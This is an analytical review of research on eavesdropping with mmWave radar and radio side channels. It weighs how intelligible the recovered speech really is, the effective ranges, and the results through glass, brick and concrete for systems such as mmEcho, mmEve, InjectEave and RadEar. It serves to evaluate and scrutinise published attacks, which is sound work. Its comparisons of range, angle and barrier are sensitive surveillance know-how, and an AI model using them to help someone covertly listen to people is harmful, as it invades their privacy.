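### Does an MCD below 8 mean usable speech?

*mmEcho* and the mmSpeech paper both treat an MCD below 8 as good enough. *mmEcho* says that speech recognisers can typically recognise such audio, whereas the mmSpeech paper says that it has good perceptual quality to human listeners.

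Both cite a 2019 journal article by Yan, Zhang and colleagues on sending inaudible commands to voice assistants. The rule also appears in an earlier paper on that attack, *DolphinAttack* (2017). The researchers measured an MCD of 3.1 for the word "Hey" when one phone played it aloud and another recorded it, and 7.6 when they sent it as ultrasound. They wrote that voice recognition systems typically accept values below 8, and took the result as encouragement to continue. They cite 2012 Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides on speech synthesis and voice conversion for this threshold.

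This line of research first used the rule as a rough check on one short word, in an attack where the device was waiting for a known command. Transcribing free conversation is much harder. Most of the synthetic voices that Kominek and colleagues tested had an MCD between about 4.5 and 6, including some that their developers considered poor, so 8 looks like a very lenient limit even in the field that MCD came from.

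Radar audio doesn't follow the rule either. mmSpeech's output had an MCD of 5.18, comfortably below 8, and a standard recogniser got 69.92% of its words wrong. Comparing systems makes things worse:

| Audio | MCD | WER |
|---|---|---|
| mmEcho, average | 3.36 | 18.10% |
| mmSpeech, tuned recogniser | 5.18 | 34.20% |
| mmSpeech, standard recogniser | 5.18 | 69.92% |
| RFSpy, average | 6.37 | 17.88% |
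| mmSpeech's raw vibration signal | 22.33 | 86.79% |

RFSpy, the attack that used a tag on a headset, has almost the same WER as mmEcho but nearly twice the MCD. Different recognisers, test sentences and versions of MCD could explain much of this mismatch. If the MCD threshold depends on all of these, a single value can't apply to every study.

Even within *mmEcho*, where the set-up changed less, MCD is only a rough guide to WER. With the radar at an angle of 45 degrees to the reflector, Hu and colleagues measured an average MCD of 3.5 and a WER of 26.75%. With a projector screen as the reflector, the MCD rose to 4.02 but the WER was almost the same, at 26.67%. In another test, the MCD was 4.16 and the WER was 45.18%. All three MCD values are about half the supposed limit, but the transcripts range from fairly good to having nearly half the words wrong.

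MCD is still useful for comparing versions of one system on the same recordings, and Kominek and colleagues cite evidence that voices improve as it falls. Treating 8 as a pass mark is a mistake. Han and colleagues do this when they describe the recordings of their worst-scoring speaker as intelligible partly because the MCD was below 7.8. Hu and colleagues apply the same threshold in reverse, concluding that a metal mesh defeated their attack because the MCD rose to 11.39. That conclusion is more plausible because the increase was so large, but a WER would have been better evidence.

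### What listeners rate

A mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings, usually from 1 to 5. How directly it measures intelligibility depends on what the researchers ask listeners, and the questions differed between two of the main radar papers.

For mmSpeech, 20 volunteers heard six original recordings and then rated the distortion in 50 reconstructed ones without knowing where they came from. A rating of 4 meant the distortion was "just perceptible, but not annoying". The average was 4.14, with individual recordings between 3.2 and 4.9. Men's voices averaged 4.22 and women's 4.06, which Han and colleagues attribute to the greater share of high frequencies in women's speech. The volunteers didn't have to write down the words, so a fluent but wrong sentence could have scored just as well.

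For mmEcho, 30 listeners rated how much of the speech had been recovered, with 4 meaning most of it, and the average was 4.09. That score is not directly comparable with the 4.14, which is a rating of sound quality.

Hu and colleagues also print sample sentences and mark the words that listeners missed, which is more informative than the average:

| Rating | Words missed | Some of the missed words |
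|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 3 of 30 (10%) | whale |
| 3 to 4 | 5 of 37 (14%) | sheet, turn |
| 2 to 3 | 8 of 26 (31%) | questions, once, only |
| 1 to 2 | 14 of 43 (33%) | seasick, patches, drowsiness |

The last two samples lost almost the same share of words, but listeners rated one lower. Hu and colleagues explain that uncommon words and gaps of several words lower the ratings, and that people couldn't understand the content of samples rated below 2. In the worst sample, listeners missed most of the words they needed to identify the subject, a remedy for seasickness.

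That sample lost about as many words as mmSpeech did with the tuned recogniser. People and software make different mistakes, and one sample isn't enough to set a threshold. Still, a transcript with a WER of 34% may miss the point of a sentence even though two-thirds of the words are right. Hu and colleagues are more lenient, describing a WER of about 45% as "within human comprehensibility". They give no listener ratings for the tests that produced that figure, though people may be able to follow audio that Google's recogniser transcribes badly.

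A transcription test like the one Wei and colleagues ran with digits would avoid most of these problems.

### The recogniser and the sentences

Listeners liked mmSpeech recordings that a speech recogniser couldn't transcribe. Han and colleagues argue that the words are there, but that the recordings also have acoustic quirks absent from the real speech the recogniser was trained on. To test this, they tuned a recogniser called SenseVoice on mmSpeech recordings, and the WER fell from 69.92% to 34.20%.

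The improvement probably means that the recordings contained information that the standard recogniser couldn't use. The tuned recogniser could instead have learned the typical wording of audiobooks and guessed more of the words. Han and colleagues partly rule this out, because they adjusted only the part of the recogniser that interprets sound and left the part that assembles words into sentences unchanged.

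The 69.92% error rate applies to an attacker who uses a standard recogniser, and the 34.20% rate to one who has first collected enough suitable recordings to tune it. The tuning data also included other recordings of the same speakers, so the lower rate doesn't show how well the recogniser would work on a stranger's speech. The recogniser also got 7.24% of words wrong on the original speech, so not all the errors come from the radar.

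The choice of sentences also affects the score. mmEcho used recordings from an English listening exam, with instructions such as "you will have a chance to check your work". These are simple and predictable, and many students have heard them before. mmSpeech's audiobook sentences are harder. One mentions a tilbury, a kind of horse-drawn carriage, which neither a recogniser nor most listeners would guess from context. So although mmEcho's average WER is 18.10% and mmSpeech's is at best 34.20%, we can't conclude that mmEcho recovers speech better. A fair comparison would need both systems to be tested on the same sentences with the same recogniser.

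Private conversation is probably easier to transcribe than audiobooks in some ways, because people use common words and repeat themselves, but harder in others, because they interrupt each other, leave sentences unfinished and mention names that no recogniser would predict.

### Words that nobody said

Modern recognisers match sounds to words and also learn which words tend to follow which. When the sound is unclear, they choose a word that fits the ones around it, which helps if the guess is right. If it is wrong, the transcript contains a plausible word that nobody said, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

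*mmWave-Whisper* uses OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, and prints some of its transcripts beside the true sentences. "He had broken into her courtyard" became "he had broken into the straight line", for a word accuracy of 50%. "His constancy to her was now rewarded" became "her consciousness of her was now in order", at 28.57%. In a third example, a promise to teach "you" a few tricks, the transcript replaced "you" with "me" and "morning" with "water". It scored 66.67%, which would count as a good result in this field, even though it was wrong about who would learn the tricks and when.

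A system that rebuilds the sound with a generative network can invent parts of it at an earlier stage. Han and colleagues describe a recording in which the vibration signal lacked low-frequency detail and the network filled it in from what it had learned in training. The result resembled the original in that case, but the same ability lets a network produce a clear consonant where the radar detected almost nothing. If the consonant is wrong, the listener may clearly hear the wrong word.

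Another mmSpeech experiment left out the second network, which had pushed the output towards sounding human. STOI fell only from 0.80 to 0.79, but the speech sounded noticeably more mechanical. Much of what makes mmSpeech's output pleasant to listen to may therefore do little to get the words right.

mmEcho has no generative network that could make up sounds. Its WER still comes from Google's recogniser, though, which can guess at unclear words as Whisper does.

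*mmWave-Whisper* defends its 44.74% word accuracy by arguing that lip readers also miss many words and fill them in from context. Partial transcripts can indeed leak private information, but a lip reader usually knows the topic, can ask the speaker to repeat something, and often knows which words were unclear. An eavesdropper with a fluent transcript has to work out which words, roughly half of them, are correct.

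## How far away do the attacks work?

Researchers have recovered whole sentences fairly accurately from up to about 6 metres away. Some papers claim longer distances, including 30 metres for headphones, but give no error rate for them. Other systems get more than half the words wrong at less than 2 metres. The results vary so much partly because researchers measure different distances and accept very different amounts of error at their maximum range.

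### Two kinds of range

"Range" can mean the distance from the radar to the reflector or from the sound source to the reflector. The first determines how far away the eavesdropper can be, and the second how much of the room the eavesdropper can hear through one object. The second distance is zero if the reflector is itself the source, as with a loudspeaker or a phone. Both distances matter when the reflector is some other object in the room, and a table that lists an attack's range as 5 metres doesn't show whether it would pick up someone standing 5 metres from that object.

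The two distances weaken the signal in different ways. Doubling the talker's distance only halves the object's movement, roughly. The radar's signal fades faster because it spreads out on the way there and again on the way back, so the power of the echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *mmEve*, a study of phone calls, give the smallest phase change that a radar can detect as

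smallest phase change = β ÷ √(signal-to-noise ratio)

where β is a constant for the radar. If the noise stays the same, doubling the radar's distance cuts the echo's power to a sixteenth, and the surface then has to move four times as far before the radar can detect it. In theory, then, moving the radar back should do more harm than moving the talker back.

Hu and colleagues tested both distances with mmEcho and found the opposite.

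### How errors grow with distance

mmEcho's radar takes its readings with chirps, which are short radio signals whose frequency rises steadily. The difference in frequency between a chirp and its echo gives a rough distance to the object, and the phase gives a much finer one. Phase alone is ambiguous because it repeats whenever the object moves by half a wavelength, about 2 millimetres, so the software uses the rough distance to work out which repeat is the right one. Each chirp then gives one precise distance, and the changes between chirps trace out the vibration. Some earlier methods needed several chirps for each reading, which restricted them to lower sound frequencies.

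In the first distance test, the radar measured a tinfoil reflector through frosted glass while a loudspeaker played English speech. The word error rate (WER) rose from 4.17% with the radar 0.5 metres from the tinfoil to 35.51% at 5 metres. In another test with the same materials, WER averaged 10.60% with the radar and the loudspeaker each 1 metre from the tinfoil.

Hu and colleagues then kept the radar 1 metre from the reflector and placed the loudspeaker at distances from 0.5 to 5 metres away. At the worst distance, presumably 5 metres, WER averaged 45.18%. So increasing the distance from 1 metre to 5 raised WER by about 25 percentage points when the radar moved and about 35 when the loudspeaker moved.

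One possible reason is that the radar's signal-to-noise ratio fell much less with distance than theory predicts. Over a tenfold increase in distance, it should fall by 40 decibels under the fourth-power rule, or by about 20 decibels for a large flat surface, which reflects more like a mirror. The measured drop was only 3.2 decibels, and Hu and colleagues don't explain why.

That ratio is also a poor guide to how many words are recovered correctly. It was slightly better with the radar 5 metres away and facing the tinfoil than with it 1 metre away at a 45-degree angle, but the WER was higher, at 35.51% compared with 26.75%.

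The survey lists mmEcho's range as 5 metres, but that was only the longest distance tested, and nearly two-thirds of the words were still right there. However, neither test placed both the radar and the talker far from the object. If each were 5 metres from it, on opposite sides, errors would presumably be higher than in either test.

Loudness also matters. Turning a loudspeaker down from 80 to 65 decibels, about the level of normal conversation, reduces the sound pressure as much as moving it 5.6 times further away in open air. With the radar and the loudspeaker each about 1 metre from the tinfoil, average WER at 65 decibels was still below 30%. Hu and colleagues don't state the volume they used in the distance tests, so the results at 5 metres may not apply to people talking normally.

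Han and colleagues varied only the radar's distance from the film in their mmSpeech tests. They found no noticeable decline up to 3 metres and a slight one at 4.5 metres. Their printed scores for 4.5 metres include a STOI of 6.62, which must be wrong because STOI can't exceed 1. That number would make sense as an MCD, so they may have mislabelled the scores.

Their frequency-weighted signal-to-noise ratio of 6.73 decibels at 4.5 metres is at least plausible. If it is correct, the decline wasn't all that slight. The ratio is 2.7 decibels below their main result at 1.5 metres, while putting glass in the way lowered it by 3.4 decibels. They don't report WER at each distance, so we don't know how many more words were lost.

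### Phone calls at one, three and eight metres

Phone calls are simpler to compare because the earpiece shakes the phone itself, so only the radar's distance varies. The published results still differ greatly.

*mmWave-Whisper* reports a word accuracy of 44.74% across five distances from 25 to 125 centimetres, with no strong link between accuracy and distance. Its researchers had expected one because accuracy fell with distance in earlier work on phones. They suggest that differences in loudness between recordings may have hidden the effect, that their speech recogniser may have handled noise better, or that the system may not be sensitive to changes in signal quality at these distances. They planned further tests at up to 5 to 8 metres.

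The same group's next paper, *Wireless-Tap* (Basak and Gowda, 2025), describes WirelessTap, which also transcribes phone calls with Whisper and has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Its word accuracy was as high as 59.25% at 50 centimetres but fell to 2% at 3 metres. Accuracy clearly depends on distance, even if the effect is hard to see below 1.25 metres.

Basak and Gowda give WirelessTap's attack range as 300 centimetres, but its useful range is much shorter. The word "the" makes up roughly 5% of ordinary English text, so a transcript of the right length that just repeated "the" would probably have scored higher than WirelessTap did at 300 centimetres.

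mmEve's results are far better, although it also measures phone earpieces and its radar uses the same frequency band. Without special processing, Wang and colleagues could recover intelligible speech only within about 2 metres, and at 4 metres noise drowned it out. They then trained a neural network to remove the radar's own noise, and report that this extended the range to between 6 and 8 metres.

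The test material was 100 Harvard sentences, a standard set for speech tests. With the phone on a tripod, the attack's STOI was 0.78 at 8 metres and 0.55 at 10 metres. A microphone 5 centimetres from the earpiece scored 0.73, and microphones 2 metres or more away scored below 0.26.

It would be odd if a radar 8 metres away really gave clearer speech than a microphone almost touching the phone. The microphone also recorded noise in the room, which explains part of the difference. But Wang and colleagues trained their network to raise STOI, the same score they then used to judge it. This can raise the score more than it improves the speech, so the score of 0.78 needs support from a test that counts correctly recognised words.

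They ran such a test only at 6 metres, with recordings from 23 phone models that volunteers held. Amazon's commercial speech recogniser had a word error rate of about 17 to 26%, depending on the phone. This is the best evidence in these papers that sentences can be recovered from more than 5 metres away.

Wang and colleagues also trained two recognisers of their own, which had a WER below 9%. *mmWave-Whisper* criticises mmEve for using the same sentences in training and testing, which is true of these two recognisers. The team trained them on recordings from 22 phones and tested them on the remaining one, but all the phones had played the same 100 sentences, so the recognisers could have done well by memorising the sentences.

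The criticism doesn't affect the 17 to 26%, because the noise-removing network was trained on a different set of speech recordings and Amazon's recogniser wasn't trained on mmEve's output. The recogniser's training data may still have included the Harvard sentences, since they are so widely used.

Wang and colleagues also tried mmEve in more realistic settings. At about 5 metres in an office and 5.5 metres in a café, with people holding their phones naturally, STOI was between 0.79 and 0.83. From a car 8.5 metres away from someone at the roadside, it was between 0.71 and 0.78. These trials used only two sentences, one about a cancelled meeting and the other giving a four-digit password. They didn't include a WER measurement or a listening test, so we don't know whether anyone could have made out the password.

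mmEve's attacker also needs a clear view of the phone. A thin sheet of paperboard hid the radar in the office trial, but otherwise nothing stood in the way.

At 6 metres, mmEve's recordings led to errors in about a fifth of the words, while WirelessTap got almost every word wrong at 3 metres. This may be partly because WirelessTap was tested on sentences with a much larger vocabulary. mmEve's noise removal may also have helped, and the phones may have played at different volumes. Without a test of both systems on the same recordings, it isn't clear which result is closer to the real risk for phone calls.

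### The effect of angle

Researchers usually measure their longest ranges with the radar facing the reflector. Turning the reflector away weakens the signal in two ways. The radar detects only movement along its line of sight, so at 45 degrees it picks up about 71% of the surface's movement and at 60 degrees only half. A smooth, flat surface also reflects much of the radio wave to the side.

In the mmEcho tests, angle mattered more than distance. With the radar 1 metre from the tinfoil, the word error rate (WER) at 45 degrees was about the same as when the radar faced the tinfoil from 3 to 4 metres away. At 60 degrees, WER reached 45.61%, which Hu and colleagues call "reasonable", although it was worse than the result from 5 metres away when facing the tinfoil.

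mmSpeech coped less well. Han and colleagues found no clear decline up to 30 degrees, but at 45 degrees MCD rose to 10.1, about twice its value in their main test. They treat this as the practical limit.

mmEve was tested for angle at 6 metres, which makes its result more useful for judging long-range attacks. PSNR, a measure of how far the speech stands out from the noise, and STOI both stayed high until the phone had turned about 40 degrees away from the radar. People on the phone often turn further than that. An eavesdropper who needs to see the back of the handset could lose the signal when the person turns round, even at a distance where the attack otherwise works.

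### Eleven and thirty metres

In the comparison tables, the vibration attack with the longest range is the system by Shi and colleagues, which worked at 11 metres. It recognised only words from a fixed list, so the result doesn't show that anyone could follow a conversation at that distance.

Yan and colleagues claim a range of 30 metres for InjectEave, their attack on circuits. It sends a radio wave into a device and picks up the audio that leaks back out.

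With its standard equipment, InjectEave's listed maximum range was 1 to 6 metres for headphones, depending on the model and on what they were plugged into, and 3 metres for a desk phone. Yan and colleagues measured these ranges by playing a single steady tone, rather than speech, through each device. They defined the maximum as the distance at which they could still detect the tone in 5 of 30 trials.

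The threshold for detecting the tone was also very low, at −33 decibels. At that level, noise across the whole audio band has about 2,000 times as much power as the tone. Software can still find the tone because all its energy is at one frequency, where there is little noise. Speech is spread over thousands of hertz, so that much noise would mask it.

One of the wireless headphones has a listed maximum of 6 metres, but that distance is for a tone. For speech, InjectEave got up to 93.7% of words right at half a metre and 4.4% at 5 metres (a WER of 95.6%). The project's website, *A New Class of Injection-Induced EM Side Channels*, lists the same maximum distances but omits that they are for a tone.

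Yan and colleagues added a power amplifier to reach 30 metres, which made the transmitted signal about 160 times as powerful. They tested two models of wireless headphones and say they recovered "audible speech information". Elsewhere in the paper they call the audio intelligible, but report no WER, STOI or listening test at 30 metres.

The distance is also longer than their own formula predicts from the extra power alone. They give the maximum range as

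maximum distance ∝ √(injected signal × secret signal ÷ noise)

where both signals are voltages. Making the transmitter 160 times as powerful raises the injected voltage by a factor of about 12.6, and the range by the square root of that, about 3.5. The 6 metres would become about 21. A more sensitive receiver, which took the range of one of these headphones past 8 metres in another test, could account for most of the difference, but they don't say which receiver they used at 30 metres. Open surroundings may also have helped.

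InjectEave is also limited because headphones, like a phone's earpiece, carry only the remote half of a call. To hear the wearer, an attacker would need the microphone's signal, which is far weaker. Yan and colleagues recovered speech from two separate microphones at no more than about 30 centimetres, even with the microphones at their most sensitive setting.

InjectEave's website says that the attack may seriously threaten everyday audio equipment "from up to tens of meters away", but its speech demonstrations are at 1 metre through a wall and 6 metres outdoors. The 30-metre result does show that some audio can leak that far, which would be a serious finding if a word count confirmed it.

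### Ranges at the same error rate

Comparing ranges at a single error rate is fairer, so the table below shows how far away each attack can keep its WER below 30%. This level is arbitrary, but low enough that someone reading the transcript could often follow the subject of a conversation.

Only mmEcho has results on both sides of 30% that are close enough to estimate where it crosses the line. If WER rises steadily between 1 and 5 metres, then for the radar's distance d

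WER = 10.60% + (35.51% − 10.60%) × (d − 1) ÷ 4

which reaches 30% at about 4.1 metres. The same calculation for the loudspeaker's distance gives about 3.2 metres. There is one rough check on the second estimate. When Hu and colleagues moved the loudspeaker back and forth between 1 and 3 metres, WER averaged 18.72%, and the straight line predicts 19.2% at the midpoint.

| System | Longest distance claimed | Distance at 30% WER |
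|---|---|---|
| InjectEave | 30 m | Between 0.5 and 5 m without the amplifier; unknown with it |
| Shi and colleagues | 11 m | Unknown; closed vocabulary |
| mmEve | 8 m | At least 6 m |
| mmEcho, radar to reflector | 5 m | About 4 m |
| mmEcho, source to reflector | 5 m | About 3 m |
| mmSpeech | 4.5 m | Above 30% at 1.5 m (34%, tuned recogniser) |
| WirelessTap | 3 m | Above 30% at 0.5 m (41%) |
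| mmWave-Whisper | 1.25 m | Above 30% on average (55%) |

mmEve ranks first, although this is based on a test at 6 metres rather than the claimed 8. Of the two systems with the longest claimed ranges, InjectEave with its standard equipment falls below mmEve and possibly below mmEcho, and the system by Shi and colleagues can't be ranked. The last three systems have no demonstrated range at this level.

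A more lenient limit of 50% changes the lower half of the table. mmSpeech would work at 1.5 metres or more with its tuned recogniser, but not with a standard one. WirelessTap would reach about 0.9 metres if its accuracy fell steadily with distance, and *mmWave-Whisper* would still miss the limit on average. mmEcho would meet the limit at every distance tested, giving it a range of at least 5 metres. We could then no longer tell whether mmEve's range was longer.

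Even at a single error rate, this comparison doesn't rank the radar systems by quality, because the test conditions differed. mmEcho's radar measured tinfoil near a loudspeaker through frosted glass, whereas mmEve's had a clear view of a phone playing so quietly that a microphone 2 metres away recorded almost nothing useful. The researchers also used different sentences and recognisers, which can change WER as much as several metres of distance can. RadEar can't be included because it reports STOI at each distance but no WER.

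Hu and colleagues' test on spoken digits, run under mmSpy's conditions, is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. As the distance increased from one to six feet (0.3 to 1.8 metres), mmEcho's accuracy fell from 97.23% to 75.72%, and mmSpy's from 80.11% to 46.60%. If range is the distance at which the error rate reaches 30%, mmSpy's is about 0.7 metres and mmEcho's is more than 1.8 metres. Both attacks were tested up to six feet, so a table of maximum ranges would show no difference between them.

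## Do the attacks work through real walls?

Most published through-wall tests used light barriers, such as glass or a sheet of wood, and the attacks usually worked through them at short range. Heavy walls are much harder to eavesdrop through. Of the mmWave systems in the table below, only Wavesdropper was tested through a masonry wall, about 12 centimetres of brick, and it got about a quarter of the words wrong. RadEar recovered speech through 15 centimetres of concrete, but it uses a much lower radio frequency and needs a planted device.

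| System | Planted device | Barriers in the tests | Result through the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmEcho | No | Drywall, wood, glass, frosted glass, cotton, polyester | WER below 13.25% |
| MILLIEAR | No | Glass, wood, plaster, cotton, polyester | MCD of about 4 or less, slightly worse for glass |
| mmPhone | Yes | Single glass, double glass, sponge, wood | STOI above 0.61 |
| mmSpeech | Yes | Glass, acrylic, cardboard | STOI of 0.69, 0.64 and 0.76 |
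| Wavesdropper | No | Glass, sponge, wood | More than 90% of words right |
| Wavesdropper | No | Brick, about 12 cm | 75.3% of words right |
| RadEar | Yes | Concrete, 15 cm | STOI from 0.92 down to 0.25, depending on the speaker's distance |

### Glass, wood and drywall

In the mmEcho barrier tests, the radar was right behind the barrier and the tinfoil reflector was a metre away on the other side. A loudspeaker played English speech a metre from the tinfoil. Hu and colleagues report a word error rate below 13.25% for all six barrier materials. Moving the radar back to 5 metres degraded the recovered speech more than any of the barriers did.

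The drywall barrier, a wooden frame with a 2-centimetre sheet on each side, was fairly similar to an ordinary office partition. The cotton and polyester results are less informative, because soft, porous materials mainly reduce echoes inside a room and let a lot of sound through. If a cotton panel were the only barrier, an eavesdropper might do just as well with a microphone.

In *MILLIEAR*, Hu, Ma and colleagues aimed a radar directly at a loudspeaker. MILLIEAR turns the measured vibration into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. A neural network then removes noise and fills in missing frequencies, having been trained on pairs of spectrograms, one from the radar and one from the original audio.

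The main MILLIEAR test was through the double glass wall of a conference room, with the radar 1.5 metres from the loudspeaker. Average MCD was below 4 for each of the four voices. Twenty volunteers gave the recovered speech an average rating of 6.83 on a scale from 0 to 10. However, they also heard the original recording, and unclear speech is much easier to follow when you already know the words. The researchers report no WER, so we don't know how much an eavesdropper without the original would have understood.

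The MILLIEAR paper also tested panels of wood, polyester, cotton, glass and plaster. MCD stayed within about 4 for all except glass, which was slightly worse. Separate tests placed the radar up to 5 metres away, but the paper doesn't say whether a barrier was in the way. The survey lists MILLIEAR as working at 5 metres and through walls, so its entry may combine results from two different tests.

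Some of the same researchers later tested mmEcho under MILLIEAR's conditions, again at 1.5 metres and through glass. Hu and colleagues report an average MCD of 2.77 for mmEcho and 3.71 for MILLIEAR. This suggests a neural network wasn't essential for recovering speech through glass, at least when the radar could measure the loudspeaker itself.

mmSpeech lost more in its barrier tests. Its STOI was 0.80 with nothing in the way, 0.76 through cardboard, 0.69 through glass and 0.64 through acrylic. The acrylic recordings had an MCD of 9.00, which is above the 8 that Hu and colleagues treat as the limit for speech recognisers. Han and colleagues give no WER for any of the barriers. A standard recogniser already got about 70% of the words wrong without a barrier, so it would probably have done worse through glass or acrylic.

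Han and colleagues describe mmSpeech as working "even through walls", but note among its limitations that heavy or absorptive structures may prevent it from capturing the vibration. Their tests with three barriers don't establish how heavy or absorptive a structure must be for that to happen.

mmPhone is unusual among the mmWave systems because it doesn't rely on measuring movement. Its planted film generates a small electric charge when sound presses on it, and the charge changes the phase of the radio wave that the film reflects. Neural processing then removes noise and restores some of the missing frequencies. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *High-Quality Speech Recovery Through Soundproof Protections via mmWave Sensing*, checked that the film was the source of the speech by removing it and repeating the test. Without the film, mmPhone recovered nothing.

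mmPhone was tested from 5 metres through sponge, wood, and one and two layers of glass, each a centimetre thick. STOI stayed above 0.61 and was lowest through double glass. The tests used spoken digits, so the scores are weak evidence of how well mmPhone would cope with sentences. A good part of the result also comes from processing, which raised STOI from 0.41 to just over 0.6 at 5 metres in a separate distance test through the glass wall.

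That test went up to 7 metres, which probably explains why the survey lists mmPhone at 7 metres and the *RadEar* table lists it at 5. The speech in the unprocessed recording stood out from the noise much less at 7 metres than at 5.

### What a barrier does to the signal

A barrier reflects some of the radio signal from its surfaces and turns some of it into heat inside. How much a surface reflects depends mainly on the material's relative permittivity ε, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric field. For a wave that hits the surface head-on,

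share of power reflected = ( (√ε − 1) ÷ (√ε + 1) )²

Ordinary glass has a permittivity of roughly 6 and dry wood roughly 2, so a glass surface reflects about 18% of the power and a wooden one about 3%. Roughness also matters. Hu and colleagues suggest that their attack worked better through frosted glass than through clear glass because the altered surface of frosted glass reflects less.

Reflection from a surface doesn't increase much with frequency, but absorption usually does. For materials that aren't strongly conductive,

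loss in decibels ≈ 27.3 × √ε × tan δ × thickness ÷ wavelength

where tan δ, called the loss tangent, describes how readily the material turns the wave's energy into heat. The wavelength here is the one in air. What counts is how many wavelengths fit into the wall's thickness:

| Radio frequency | Wavelengths in 15 cm |
|---|---|
| 915 MHz | 0.5 |
| 60 GHz | 30 |
| 77 GHz | 38 |

A wall that absorbed 1 decibel at 915 MHz would absorb about 84 decibels at 77 GHz if its permittivity and loss tangent were the same at both frequencies. That would leave nearly 80% of the power at 915 MHz and about one part in 250 million at 77 GHz. A radar signal crosses the wall twice, which doubles the loss in decibels.

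In real materials, the loss tangent changes with frequency and increases with moisture, but the calculation still shows why thickness matters so much at short wavelengths. A thin, dry sheet of drywall may weaken the signal only slightly at any of these frequencies, but 15 centimetres of damp concrete can let a 915 MHz signal through and stop one at 77 GHz.

The mmEcho tests also recorded the radar's signal-to-noise ratio for each barrier:

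| Barrier | Signal-to-noise ratio | Drop from no barrier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.61 dB | – |
| Polyester | 29.59 dB | 1.0 dB |
| Cotton | 29.43 dB | 1.2 dB |
| Wood | 29.14 dB | 1.5 dB |
| Drywall | 28.78 dB | 1.8 dB |
| Frosted glass | 28.09 dB | 2.5 dB |
| Glass | 27.12 dB | 3.5 dB |

The order is plausible and fits the MILLIEAR results, where glass was also the worst material, but the drops seem too small. By the formula above, reflection alone would weaken the signal by about 3.4 decibels over two crossings of a glass pane, which leaves almost none of the measured drop to absorption. The same ratio also fell by only 3.2 decibels when the radar moved ten times further away. The ratio seems to understate changes in signal strength, so these figures shouldn't be used to predict the effect of a thicker wall.

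Even the order of the materials may not hold for other barriers. In the mmSpeech tests, results were worse through acrylic than through glass, although acrylic normally reflects less. The thickness of the sheets may explain this. Echoes from the front and back of a sheet can reinforce or cancel each other, and at these wavelengths a difference in thickness of less than a millimetre can change which happens, so a result for one pane of glass may not apply to another.

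### A brick wall

*Wavesdropper* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that mmWave signals can get through some masonry. It measured the movement of skin near a speaker's throat and tried to recognise words from a list of 57. For the barrier tests, five volunteers sat still 2.5 metres from the radar and said each word ten times. The barriers were the soundproof glass of a conference room, a sound-absorbing sponge wall, a wooden folding wall and the brick wall of an office.

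Accuracy was above 90% through the three lighter barriers and 75.3% through the brick, compared with under 2% for random guessing among 57 words. Shi and colleagues' view that mmWave signals don't normally get through walls therefore seems too strong for a brick wall of this thickness.

Wavesdropper's results don't show that mmEcho or MILLIEAR would also work through brick. According to the survey, Wavesdropper uses only sound frequencies below 200 Hz, where the vibration is relatively strong. Systems that reconstruct whole sentences also need higher frequencies, where the vibration is usually much weaker even without a wall. A wall that leaves enough signal to choose between 57 words could easily hide the detail needed to reconstruct unrestricted speech. Wavesdropper was also trained on recordings of the same volunteers it was tested on, which made its task easier.

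The 5-metre range that the survey gives for Wavesdropper doesn't apply to brick either. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy above 83% at up to 5 metres in the soundproof conference room, but they tested brick at 2.5 metres.

### RadEar and the concrete wall

RadEar uses a reader outside the room and a battery-free tag inside it. The reader sends a radio signal through the wall, and the tag returns a signal that carries the sound. Both signals are below 1 GHz, so even a thick wall is thinner than one wavelength. Wang and colleagues tested RadEar with a 15-centimetre concrete wall that they call "impermeable to mmWave signals". They don't report testing a mmWave radar on that wall, but the claim is plausible because absorption can increase quickly with frequency.

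They also don't describe a matching test without the wall, so we can't tell how much the concrete itself reduced the quality. What they did measure is the effect of the speaker's distance from the tag, with the tag and reader in fixed positions:

| Speaker to tag | STOI | PESQ (1 to 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.92 | 3.46 |
| 1 m | 0.89 | 3.32 |
| 1.5 m | 0.84 | 3.19 |
| 2 m | 0.71 | 2.92 |
| 2.5 m | 0.67 | 2.83 |
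| 3 m | 0.56 | 2.51 |
| 4 m | 0.50 | 2.31 |
| 5 m | 0.34 | 1.62 |
| 6 m | 0.25 | 1.17 |

Close to the tag, RadEar's STOI scores are among the best in this comparison, and they were measured through the heaviest wall. They fall steeply with distance, to 0.39 at 4.5 metres. That is lower than the score for mmSpeech's raw vibration signal, from which a recogniser got 87% of the words wrong. RadEar's error rate could differ, because recordings with similar STOI scores can have different error rates, but the low score suggests that little of the speech would be usable at that distance.

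Lin and colleagues treat a STOI of 0.6 as satisfactory intelligibility, citing research in which people recognised more than 70% of the words in standard test sentences when the score was above that level. RadEar's score falls to 0.6 when the speaker is about 2.8 metres from the tag, estimated by drawing a straight line between the measurements on either side. That range would cover a small office or one end of a meeting table, but not a large conference room. It is only a rough guide, because there is no count of how many words listeners recognised in RadEar's own recordings.

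These results don't support the 8 metres in the *RadEar* comparison table. With the speaker that far from the tag, STOI would probably be below 0.1, judging by the decline between 4.5 and 6 metres. In the tests with the reader up to 5 metres from the tag, Wang and colleagues mainly examined the effect of the angle between the two, which mattered much less than distance. They scored these tests only with SI-SDR, so the results don't show how intelligible the speech was.

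If the 8 metres is the sum of the two distances, the researchers report no experiment with that total. The tests support a claim of reasonably clear speech up to nearly 3 metres from the tag, and the tag reader has to be fairly close to the other side of the wall.

RadEar also requires someone to enter the room and place the tag. Once the tag is inside, a soundproof concrete room may offer little protection, but the attack is not evidence that anyone could listen through the walls without first entering the room.

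### Precision and penetration

A shorter wavelength makes small movements easier to measure but thick walls harder to penetrate. Going from 915 MHz to 77 GHz makes the phase shift from a given movement about 84 times larger. In the simple absorption model above, it also makes the wall's loss in decibels about 84 times larger. Each extra 10 decibels cuts the remaining power to a tenth, so as the wall gets thicker, the loss soon outweighs the benefit of the larger phase shift.

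The phase shift at 77 GHz is 84 times larger than at 915 MHz. By the formula for the smallest detectable phase change, a 77 GHz radar can therefore tolerate a signal-to-noise ratio about 7,000 times (38 decibels) lower. If everything else were equal, it would keep its advantage until the wall absorbed about 19 decibels more in each direction than at 915 MHz. Real systems also differ in power, antennas and noise, so 19 decibels is a rough estimate rather than a practical limit. But it fits the test results, in which mmWave radar works through glass and drywall, does worse with brick and has not yet been shown to recover speech through thick concrete.

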